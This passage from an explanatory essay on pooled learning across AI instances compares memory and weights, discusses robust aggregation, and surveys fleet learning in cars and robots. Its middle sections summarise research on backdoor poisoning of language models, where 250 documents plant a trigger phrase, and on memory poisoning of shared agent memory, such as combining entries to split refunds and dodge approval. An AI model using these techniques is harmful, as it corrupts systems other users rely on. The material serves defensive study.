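| Search | 22.7% | 34.6% | Day 2, after a skill changed, and day 4, after a retest of the same skills |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | Day 2, after a skill changed |
| Safety | 24.0% | 32.0% | Day 5, after a retest of the same skills |

The last column shows that the whole gain in safety, and more than a third of the gain in search, appeared after nights when the system retested the existing skills unchanged. Some of the improvement may therefore be luck, since a system that always carries forward its best result will count lucky runs as progress. The experiment also didn't compare the group with a single user who did eight times as much work, so it doesn't show how much the users gained from one another.

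A smaller test by Ma and colleagues suggests that written skills are better at passing on fixed rules than judgement. One round of changes raised the score for saving a report in the required place and format from 28% to 100%. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41% to 48%.

Who contributes also matters. In CoMIC, small models on local servers send their experience to a larger model in the cloud, which returns advice to all of them. The small models sometimes succeeded on tasks where an ordinary agent with memory failed every time, and they improved further when stronger agents also contributed experience.

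### Finding the right skill in a large library

A growing memory is useful only if instances can find what they need in it. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested GPT-4o and a smaller version with libraries of 5 to 200 skills. The models chose the right skill more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to half its maximum, or about 48%, at around 84 skills. If all skills are needed equally often, expanding the library from 84 to 200 skills would gain nothing, because an agent could use only about 40 of them correctly in either case.

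*Skill-Use* (2026) reports less discouraging results from tests of libraries with 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. Performance dropped when the library grew from one skill to ten, especially for weaker models, but hardly changed after that. Most failures came from agents that used no skill, so telling agents more clearly when to look for one might help more than shrinking the library.

The effect of a library's size is also easy to confuse with the effect of its quality. When Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, enlarged a library from 200 skills to 2,000, the share of defective skills also rose, from 15% to 90%. The success rate of an agent that searched the library by wording and similarity fell from 43.4% to 35.9%, while that of an agent that used a language model to rank the skills fell by only 1.6 points.

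Better search can prevent much of the damage. In tests with GPT-5.2 Codex, *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) found that loading the whole library used an average of 1.9 million tokens for 500 skills and 5.8 million for 2,000. Searching for relevant skills kept the figure between 1.1 and 1.4 million. Similarity search can miss a skill that another skill depends on, so Graph-of-Skills also follows links between skills. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 25.0 with the full library, 19.3 with similarity search and 31.0 when the search also followed links. *Memento-Skills* trains its search program to predict which skill will succeed, instead of which has the most similar description.

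Cleaning the library takes little compute but has modest effects. SkillOps merges duplicates, repairs or removes failing skills, and adds missing checks. It finds identical skills by comparing short codes computed from their contents, which misses duplicates that are worded differently. The work grows in proportion to the number of skills rather than the number of pairs, and 2,000 skills take less than a second. At 200 skills, cleaning raised other agents' success rates by 0 to 2.9 points. Song and colleagues' own agent stayed near 80% even with 2,000 skills, but it also had a better planner and, in some tests, correct task details that the other agents lacked.

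Li (2026) reviewed 124 papers in *Dynamic Agent Skills* and concluded that simple search can get worse as libraries grow. For pooled learning, this means g could fall towards zero once search becomes the bottleneck, even while instances continue to discover useful things.

### What each channel does well

| | Weights | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hours or longer, for training, tests and release | Seconds to a day, depending on the checks |
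| Capacity | Limited by the size of the model | Almost unlimited storage, but a limited context window |
| Depth of skill | Can include skills that nobody can put into words | Best for facts, procedures and examples |
| Cost per use | Almost nothing extra | A search and more text to read every time |
| Forgetting | New training can damage old skills | Entries stay intact but can become harder to find |
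| Inspection and reversal | Hard to find or remove a single lesson | People can read, edit or delete an entry |
| New model version | Needs training again | Usually carries over, but needs retesting |

*Always-On Agents* (2026) gives as the main reason for keeping memory outside the weights that it is easier to inspect and reverse. If the bank's rule about lost cards is wrong, an employee can delete it from the external memory in a minute. If the rule were in the weights, the bank would have to retrain the model or return to an earlier version, losing everything else the model had learned since.

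Knowledge in weights can also be less flexible than it looks. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) cites research that found models often struggle to use such knowledge in tasks or formats that differ from those in training.

An adapter works only with the base model it was made for, but written procedures can be used with other models. If the bank switches to a new model every few months, its notes may outlast several rounds of training. The bank can reduce this disadvantage of weights by keeping the original records and training each new model on them.

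### Putting the same experience through both channels

Direct comparisons of sharing through weights and sharing through memory have produced conflicting results. In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a cube. A teacher model could look up lessons and pictures from its own past attempts, and Tu trained adapters for the same model on the teacher's recorded moves. Training on the moves alone led to 25 successes in 100 attempts, and adding the lessons to the training material raised this only to 26. Another trained version succeeded 15 times on its own and 49 times when it could look up the teacher's lessons. The original model, with no adapter, succeeded 48 times with the same lessons.

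Tu's explanation is that training taught the models an average correction, which they applied wherever the cube was, while the memory supplied a correction that suited the situation. But the memory contained pictures, while the training material described the lessons only in words, so the two didn't carry quite the same information. With 100 attempts per version, the test of training had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a ten-point improvement. On a harder task, memory's advantage was 6 points, which could have been due to chance.

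*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on experience worked slightly better than giving it access to the same experience in memory. On text-based household tasks, a model with access to stored experience succeeded 82.1% of the time. A model trained on that experience succeeded 85.1% of the time without access to the store and 90.3% with it. Training alone beat memory alone on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.9 points, and combining the two was always best.

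Training may have worked better for household tasks because the same routines recur, while the arm needed a different correction for each position. Wu and colleagues (2026), in a comparison that Tu describes, also found that the best channel depends on the lesson. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, procedures and facts about the current state worked better in context. General lessons worked better in the weights, which is the opposite of what Tu found.

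### Writing first and training later

Since memory and weights have different strengths, a company can store lessons in memory immediately and train on them later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends weights for common patterns and retrieval for rare cases. At the bank, the rule about lost cards could go into memory this afternoon and into the weights next month, if it is still correct.

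The bank must then decide when to remove the rule from memory. ENGRAM tests each skill on examples kept out of training, running the trained model without access to memory and the original model with access. It removes a skill's records only if the trained model does about as well as the original or better and also passes a minimum score.

Yang and colleagues tested this rule on general-knowledge questions with a store of 600 records. The model scored 71.1 with all the records, but only 66.8 when nearly all of them were removed straight after training, so training on a lesson doesn't guarantee that the model has learned it. Removing the 331 records selected by ENGRAM's test gave a score of 70.9, while removing 331 at random gave 67.6.

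Using both channels isn't always faster. On the household tasks, the combined system read 43% less text per task than memory alone, but took 66 seconds instead of 44.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To compare sharing through weights and sharing through memory fairly, researchers would have to start from the same model and give both channels the same information, including any pictures. They would have to use new tasks, check that older skills still work, and count all the resources used, including training, tests, and every token that instances read while the lessons remain useful. They would also need to measure both channels at the same times after a discovery, because memory may be the only channel that has passed anything on after an hour, while the weights may be ahead after a month.

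The tests also need about 330 attempts with each version, compared with Tu's 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 25% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level.

The Tu and Yang studies each compared the channels on a fixed body of experience, so neither shows which channel gains more as a collective grows. Finding g for each channel would also require varying the number of contributing instances. Memory could outperform weights with a few hundred records but fall behind with a few hundred thousand if instances can no longer find the right ones.

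## Checking contributions before they are pooled

Weights and memory both pass on whatever goes into them, so a collective that spreads good lessons quickly spreads bad ones just as quickly. If each of a thousand instances independently has a 0.1% chance of submitting a harmful contribution, the pool contains at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

With 10,000 instances, the probability is over 99.99%.

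This near-certainty alone doesn't justify keeping pools small. Ten times as many instances submit ten times as many lessons, both good and bad, and each lesson reaches ten times as many users. If the good outweighs the harm in a small collective, it does so in a large one too, provided that the pooling method limits the harm any single contribution can do, which plain averaging does not.

### How one number ruins an average

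Researchers call a contribution Byzantine if it may be arbitrarily wrong, whether because of a software bug, bad data or malice. Suppose five of a bank's instances report that customers take 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 days to return a form. The average and the median (the middle value) are both 10. If a fault turns the 12 into 1,200, the average rises to about 248, but the median is still 10.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no weighted average of all contributions can withstand even one bad contributor. A contributor that knows the other numbers can choose the result. For example, if four instances report numbers that add up to 38, a fifth can make the average 50 by reporting 212.

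When instances send weight updates, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value separately for each weight. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Dropping one number from each end of the faulty list leaves 9, 10 and 11, which average 10. A company using the trimmed mean has to estimate how many contributions might be bad, which the median doesn't require.

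Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, chooses one instance's whole update. To tolerate f bad contributions among N, a server:

1. measures the squared distance between every two updates;
2. adds up, for each update, the distances to its N − f − 2 closest neighbours;
3. uses the update with the lowest total.

For the five numbers with f = 1, each total covers two neighbours. The totals are 5 for the report of 8, 2 for 9, 2 for 10, 5 for 11, and about 2.8 million for 1,200. Krum breaks ties by the order of the contributors, so it picks 9. Krum leaves distant updates out of each total because several bad contributors could otherwise work together to shift the centre and get one of their own chosen. The guarantee requires N to be greater than 2f + 2, so bad contributors must be a minority.

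Krum requires the server to compare every pair of updates across all the weights, which pooling doesn't otherwise involve. Its computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of contributors, while the median's grows only in proportion to that number.

### The error that more contributors can't remove

How well can any such rule do? Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, considered N machines with n records each, of which a share α are bad. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee is

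α/√n + 1/√(nN)

The table gives this error for 100 records per instance, in units of the spread of a single record.

| Instances | No bad contributors | 5% bad contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0150 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 |

Honest instances with 100 records each differ by about 0.1 through chance, so a bad contributor that stays within this range looks honest. If 5% of contributors are all off by 0.1 in the same direction, they shift the pooled result by 0.005, however many instances there are. Growing from 10,000 instances to a million then cuts the error by only 15%, instead of the 90% expected without bad contributors. Giving each instance four times as many records would halve the shift, so it again helps to wait for more records rather than add instances.

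The error floor exists only if the share of bad contributors, α, stays the same as the fleet grows. If the number of faulty machines stays at 50, for example, α shrinks and the error tends to zero.

Yin and colleagues also trained a simple model to recognise digits on 40 machines, two of which had wrong labels. Averaging the machines' updates reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%, while using the median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%. The faulty machines sent updates of moderate size, so a filter for extreme values might have missed them.

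### Rare lessons that look like faults

These results assume that honest contributors have similar data. Suppose three instances each learn a different lesson, and each lesson changes a different weight, giving the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average keeps a third of every lesson, but the median, taken weight by weight, is (0, 0, 0), so all three lessons are lost.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found the same problem with handwritten digits. In one experiment, 20 honest workers had different digits, some much rarer than others. In another, with balanced data, five of 25 workers copied an honest worker's updates.

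| Rule | Accuracy, all workers honest | Accuracy, five copying |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median | 80.4% | 64.3% |

In the first experiment, the models trained with Krum and the median had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. In the second, no filter could have removed the copies, because they were identical to honest contributions. An AI collective can produce such duplicates without malice when many instances encounter the same case.

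Later theory confirms that differences between honest contributors make protection harder. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, explain that a server can confuse a wrong update with a correct one from a worker with unusual data. The error that remains is at least proportional to the share of bad contributors multiplied by how much the honest ones differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that the share of bad contributors must also stay below

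1/(2 + B²)

where B measures how quickly honest workers' disagreement grows as the overall slope gets steeper. If B is zero, the limit is one half. If B is 1 it is a third, and if B is 2 it is a sixth.

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is bucketing, which averages contributions in small random groups before applying the median or Krum. The group averages resemble each other more than individual contributions do, but one bad contribution spoils its group's average. With groups of ten, 1% of contributors (ten among 1,000) can spoil 10% of the groups. "Fixing by Mixing" instead replaces each update with the average of that update and its nearest neighbours.

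Another option is clipping, which keeps every contribution but limits how far each one can move the result. With a starting estimate of 10 and a limit of 5, the bank's five reports count as changes of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +5. These average +0.6, so the new estimate is 10.6. Clipping matched plain averaging when all the workers were honest, and scored 91.5% when five were copying.

None of these rules suits the bank's lost-card case, in which one instance in a thousand discovers a better order of steps. The median would discard the discovery, and clipping would shrink it at least as much as averaging does. The bank could instead try the new order in a test copy of its software, because one successful trial is better evidence than the habits of the other 999 instances.

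### When the majority shares a mistake

If eleven reviewers each wrongly approve 20% of bad lessons, and their mistakes are independent, a majority approves only about 1.2% of them. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case.

Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula for effective sample size, those three models are equivalent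 to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Telling copies to think differently may not help much. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an unsuccessful effort to make votes on competition maths more independent by giving each attempt its own reasoning strategy.

Model judges have a similar weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues also tested models as judges, and the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), a language-model judge rejected 0%, 1% and 68% of false claims in three sets of tests.

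A company therefore needs some checks that don't depend on the model's judgment, such as a program that runs the code, a record of whether the dispute went through, or a human reviewer. If a thousand copies submit the same lesson, the bank should count it as one claim until something outside the model confirms it.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

A bigger pool of clean data doesn't necessarily dilute bad data either. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase but otherwise behave normally. Researchers call this a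 backdoor.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

This seems to contradict Yin and colleagues' formula, in which a fixed number of bad contributors becomes harmless as the pool grows. A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so training on it does not remove the response. The formula describes how well a model learns its whole task, which a backdoor hardly affects.

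If the number of bad documents matters rather than their share, filters have to improve as the pool grows. Suppose 0.1% of contributions teach the same backdoor, and no more than 100 of these may enter the bank. The filter has to stop 90% of them in a pool of a million contributions, and 99.9% in a pool of 100 million. Random faults are less dangerous because they don't all teach the same thing, but a mistake that copies share could build up like a backdoor.

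In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor, but didn't test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training. Anthropic also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the model.

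### Defending a shared memory

A bad entry in a shared memory can do harm as soon as an instance reads it. *SMSR* (2026) points out that agents store useful experience through the same route that an attacker would use, and that one user's conversations can affect everyone else's. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that storing and retrieving more freely makes agents better at long tasks but also exposes them to more attacks. Agents also write errors into their own memory, and *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) argues that a defence designed against attackers doesn't limit these. *Always-On Agents* cites research in which a biased evaluator's judgements spread through stored records to later agents, and no level of contamination was safe.

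Checking each entry when it arrives catches openly harmful ones, but *MemPoison* (2026) shows that others do harm only in combination or only in a particular situation. At the bank, the pool might contain one note that refunds below $50 need no approval and another that a refund can be paid in several parts. Both are true, but an instance that reads them together could split a large refund into parts below $50 and pay it without approval.

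An entry's apparent history can also mislead. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, explains that an agent's own summary can make an untrusted claim look trustworthy, and that an attacker can fake agreement. Louck's system therefore uses an entry's original source to determine whether it can trigger actions such as payments. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes tracking who may read each entry, which version is current, where it came from and how it spreads. With these records, the bank could withdraw a bad rule and any later rules that instances derived from it.

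### How the cost of vetting grows

Checking contributions takes compute and human time. It also delays good lessons. If a lesson stays useful for 30 days and the check takes three, the collective loses a tenth of the lesson's value.

Filters reject some good contributions along with the bad. Suppose 10,000 contributions include ten bad ones, and a filter catches 90% of the bad ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the good. It stops nine bad contributions and discards about 500 good ones. If the rejections are random and the learning elasticity is 0.1, losing 5% of the pool lowers each instance's productivity by only about 0.5%. ShareMem's agents performed almost as well when a stricter threshold cut their stored attempts by more than four-fifths. But a filter that rejects whatever looks unusual loses the rare lessons, each of which may be worth far more than a typical one.

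The threshold is hard to set. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested agents that work with health records and found that a strict threshold can block every entry, while a loose one misses subtle attacks. Watching for crashes and odd behaviour cannot replace these checks. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), 15.3% of runs looked normal but gave wrong results, and 40.3% took an unusual course but still reached the right answer.

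Defenders of pooled learning can reply that one check serves every instance. If a person spends ten minutes reviewing a rule that saves each instance a minute a day, a thousand instances save that much time in about 14 minutes, and a million do so in less than a second. The argument is even stronger for weights because a company can test each new version once for the whole fleet, as Cursor does, though a test of ordinary performance would still miss a backdoor.

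But the number of lessons to check also grows. If each instance submits one every 100 days and a person reviews them all, one full-time reviewer can keep up with about 4,800 instances. A million instances would need about 208 reviewers. The cost of central review therefore grows in proportion to N, so the cost per instance stays constant. If the company doesn't hire more reviewers, lessons queue and vetting becomes a contention cost. Checking for harmful combinations is harder, because 10,000 entries form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. The bank could check each new entry only against related ones, but it would miss some harmful ones.

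Sampling can keep the amount of checking fixed as the pool grows. A random sample of 1,000 contributions gives an equally good estimate of the share of bad ones whether the pool holds 100,000 or 100 million. But all the bad contributions outside the sample stay in the pool. Sampling works better for finding faulty instances than for removing bad contributions. If an instance has submitted 100 bad contributions, checking a random 10% of its work will almost certainly find at least one of them.

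Tiered admission applies light checks to every contribution and intensive checks only to doubtful or high-stakes ones. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that scores each attempt for completion, consistency with the evidence, valid execution and usefulness elsewhere. It checks uncertain cases again and stores its confidence with the entry, so doubtful experience has less influence. If only 1% of the million instances' lessons go to a human reviewer, the company needs about two reviewers instead of 208. The review work still grows in proportion to N, unless the company merges duplicates before review and the number of distinct lessons grows more slowly than N.

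The reduction in human review depends on whether the initial checks pick out the right 1% of contributions for people to examine. If the verifier is another copy of the same model, it may be most confident about the mistakes that all the copies share, and those mistakes would then never reach a human reviewer.

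## What existing fleets of cars, robots and coding assistants show

Cars, robots and coding assistants already pool what they learn, so their records could in principle provide an estimate of the learning elasticity g. This requires records from a fleet whose size changed while the training method, compute and time stayed the same. Commercial fleets rarely meet that condition, although some smaller experiments come close.

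### How a fleet of cars learns

Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry and a driver swerves round it. A sudden swerve is a trigger, one of the events the car's software is set to record, so the car saves a few seconds of video and sensor readings and uploads them later. At the company, a program discards clips that resemble thousands it already has, and engineers can set the fleet to collect more clips of objects in the road. People or software then label what each clip contains, or the training program skips the labels and uses the driver's steering as the example to imitate.

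After training, the new model runs in the background on customers' cars without controlling them, and engineers examine the moments when it would have acted differently from the driver. If it does well, the company releases it to a few cars and then to the rest. Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI at Tesla, said in a 2021 conference talk that his team had used 221 triggers, collected a million ten-second clips and gone through seven rounds of background testing for one new vision system.

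Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also has a continuous learning loop built around a single large model, according to its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025). A driverless car has no driver to correct it, so a company needs other ways to find the car's mistakes, such as replaying scenes in simulation.

The loop requires almost no coordination between cars, but it also means the fleet learns nothing from many of the miles it drives. A car on an empty motorway may go hours without setting off a trigger.

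### Supervised miles and driverless miles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and navigates while the owner watches the road. Customers drove about 6 million miles with it in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). The cumulative total passed 10 billion miles in May 2026 (Electrek, *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles*, 2026). By late November it was 18 billion, about 40% of it in cities, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). The total includes years of driving with older software, and it measures how much people used FSD, not how much data Tesla trained on.

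Waymo's main figure covers only miles without a human driver. It reached 270 million by the end of June 2026, Waymo said in September.

Tesla also has a robotaxi service, which it started in June 2025 with about a dozen supervised cars. In July 2026 it claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). The figure reached one million by early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026), and six million on 24 November. On 2 December Tesla claimed ten million "autonomous" miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) points out that these may include supervised driving. With about 1,300 cars, adding four million miles in eight days would take 385 miles per car per day, so the six million and ten million counts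 may not measure the same thing.

### Why the crash rates are hard to compare

In October 2026, Tesla reported 1,579 major collisions in North America over twelve months and 9.48 billion supervised miles. A collision is major if an airbag or another restraint deploys. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* ("One serious collision every 9.7 million km") gives Tesla's comparison:

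| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | 6.0 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.0 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them (before 2014) | 0.85 million |
| Estimated US average | 0.66 million |

Tesla advertises the ninefold gap between the first row and the last, but manually driven Teslas with active safety features already go three times as far between collisions as the US average. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman notes that the average includes much older cars and calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery". Tesla's cars also report their own collisions, while Tesla's published method calculates the US average from a government sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Tesla acknowledges that unreported crashes and other differences could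 make the average too high or too low.

Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is fairer, though owners may use FSD more on easy roads. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting requests for regulatory exemptions, therefore compares rates within each class of road. Major collisions were still 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD. But the owner can take over at any moment, so these rates reflect the combined performance of the driver and the software. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any point in the preceding five seconds, which includes collisions just after the software hands back control. Nobody knows, however, how many collisions the owners prevented.

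The robotaxi figures are less favourable. Tesla reported 14 crashes involving its Austin fleet to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, over roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026. Electrek puts this at about four times the human rate in similar conditions. The rate of one crash per 57,000 miles isn't directly comparable with the one per six million, because companies have to report much milder crashes to the regulator than those that set off an airbag. More than half of the 800,000 miles must have had a supervisor on board, since Tesla's unsupervised total was only 380,000 five months later.

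Tesla said that those 380,000 miles had passed without a notable incident. By its own estimate, the average American driver has a major collision every 660,000 miles, so that driver's chance of covering the same distance without one is

e^(−380,000/660,000) ≈ 56%

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo takes its human benchmark from surface streets. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review, but analysts note that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Tesla's customers use FSD almost anywhere, including on motorways, which usually have fewer collisions per mile.

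### What Tesla and Waymo show about fleet size

By mid-2026, Tesla's customers had driven at least 37 times as far with Full Self-Driving (FSD) as Waymo's cars had without a driver. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, once suggested that six billion miles of data would be enough for safe unsupervised driving, and later raised the figure to about ten billion. Tesla's customers have now driven 18 billion miles with FSD and still have to watch the road. Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver long before its cars had covered one billion miles. Driverless taxis in mapped cities therefore don't require a vast customer fleet.

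This doesn't show that g is small, because Tesla and Waymo differ in more than the amount of data they have. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls combining different sensors indispensable. Waymo also chose where to operate and began work in 2009 as a Google project. Tesla might have done far worse with a tenth of its data, and Waymo might have done better with ten times as much. In Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*, Waymo calls the route from driver assistance to full autonomy a "false summit", though as Tesla's competitor it has an interest in criticizing that route.

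Tesla's large fleet may not be the reason its robotaxis have accumulated miles faster than Waymo's. Waymo needed ten years to drive its first ten million autonomous miles, and Tesla says it covered that distance in about a year and a half. But Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) explains that Waymo's early work predates modern deep learning, and most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which place fewer restrictions on them.

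Comparing one company with its own past removes some of these differences. In early 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Between that report and October's, total supervised distance roughly doubled and collisions per mile fell by about 12%. Taken at face value, these figures give a scaling exponent a of about 0.18.

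But Tesla was also changing its software, its computers and its training methods. In the release notes for FSD version 15, Tesla says a new vision system made critical interventions 25 times rarer, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla trained that system on millions of internet videos. If the claim is right, one of the largest gains Tesla has announced came at least partly from data its fleet didn't collect. In the same notes, Tesla describes navigation that learns from the fleet's choice of routes, but gives no figure for that improvement.

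Waymo's record is just as hard to interpret. Its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 127 million miles, and 94% fewer over about 220 million. According to Waymo, the 94% represents 47 fewer crashes, so its cars had about three where human drivers would have had 50. With so few crashes, chance alone could explain the improvement. Crashes that deploy an airbag are more common, and the reduction in those was 82% at both distances. All these percentages are cumulative, so recent progress changes them slowly. The mix of cities also changed as the fleet grew.

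### Scaling studies on driving data

Researchers can control these differences much better by training models on different amounts of recorded driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million weights, to take five seconds of a scene and predict how eight road users would move over the next eleven.

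For each computing budget C, they worked out the best combination of model size and training examples:

best model size ∝ C^0.63
best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing, the model should therefore be about 4.3 times as large and train on 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide a computing budget, so neither is the scaling exponent a. But the study's formula has the same form as Chinchilla's, so the ratio 0.63/0.44 implies that the exponent for data is about 1.4 times the exponent for model size.

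The best driving model was about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same amount of computing. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because driving models need more data to learn uncommon behaviour. The loss fell roughly as a power of the amount of computing, but the curve flattened as if approaching a floor. That floor could come from the real unpredictability of traffic, or from the limited data and the simplified description of each scene.

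Better prediction doesn't guarantee better driving. An open-loop test compares a predicted path with the recorded one, so a mistake never affects what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its plan and must respond to the result. Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained their models to follow a route, then ran them through 30-second simulated scenarios. A car failed if it caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell roughly as a power of the computing used in training, so the gains carried over to simulated driving. However, the training runs that used more computing had larger models as well as more data, and nobody tested these models on a road.

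Other studies disagree about whether gains in path prediction carry over to closed-loop driving, where the model controls the car. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving and tested them in an Nvidia simulator. In its review of earlier work, *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes those models' gains as roughly log-linear in both kinds of test, meaning that each doubling of the data added a similar improvement. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), the error in predicted paths followed a power law closely, but closed-loop driving did not keep improving as the data grew.

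*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that when models learned by imitating recorded drivers, their gains in simulated driving levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. With reinforcement learning, performance had nearly levelled off by 10,000. A large fleet could collect that many scenes in minutes, but the plateau may reflect the limits of the models and the simulator more than those of driving itself. *DriveVLA-W0* reports that extra data helps more when a model also learns to predict what the camera will see next, which gives it far more to learn from than the driver's actions alone.

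All these studies increased the amount of driving, not the number of cars. One car driving eight hours a day would take nearly three years to record 8,192 hours, and 8,192 cars could do it in one hour. The single car's data would cover every season on a few roads, while the fleet's would cover thousands of roads during a single hour. The fleet's data might well be more useful, since robots learned more from new kitchens than from repeated demonstrations, but a study that counts only hours can't show this.

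### Robot arms that share experience

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning and Large-Scale Data Collection*, by Levine, Pastor and colleagues, describes a 2016 Google experiment in which between 6 and 14 robot arms tried to pick objects out of bins. The arms made about 800,000 attempts over two months, and one network learned from all of them. A network trained on roughly the first eighth of the data failed in nearly half of its test grasps, while one trained on all the data failed in fewer than a fifth. The extra data came from both more weeks of work and more arms, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

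*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, by Gu, Holly and colleagues and also from 2016, came closer. One or two arms practised opening a door while a separate program trained the network. Two arms learned clearly faster than one and reached a 100% success rate after about two and a half hours. The experiment varied the number of robots while keeping the task and method the same, as an estimate of g requires, but it compared only one robot with two.

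Later projects moved robots into ordinary workplaces. For *Deep RL at Scale* (2023), Google had 23 mobile robots sort rubbish in office buildings. They made about 540,000 attempts at practice stations and only about 32,500 at real bins. For *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained robots on their own attempts and on corrections by people. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns images and instructions into movements.) This training more than doubled the robots' hourly output and roughly halved their failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso.

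Robot datasets are also getting closer in size to driving datasets. Generalist AI, another robotics company, reported in *GEN-0* (2025) that it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It collected this data for training, not from robots doing paid work. Tesla mentions in its version 15 notes that its cars and its humanoid robot, Optimus, share a vision system, but it doesn't report a gain for the robot.

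These later projects measured their gains by comparing training methods or stages of training, not fleets of different sizes. *Open X-Embodiment* did compare pooled data with separate data, but the pooled data came from different types of robot.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

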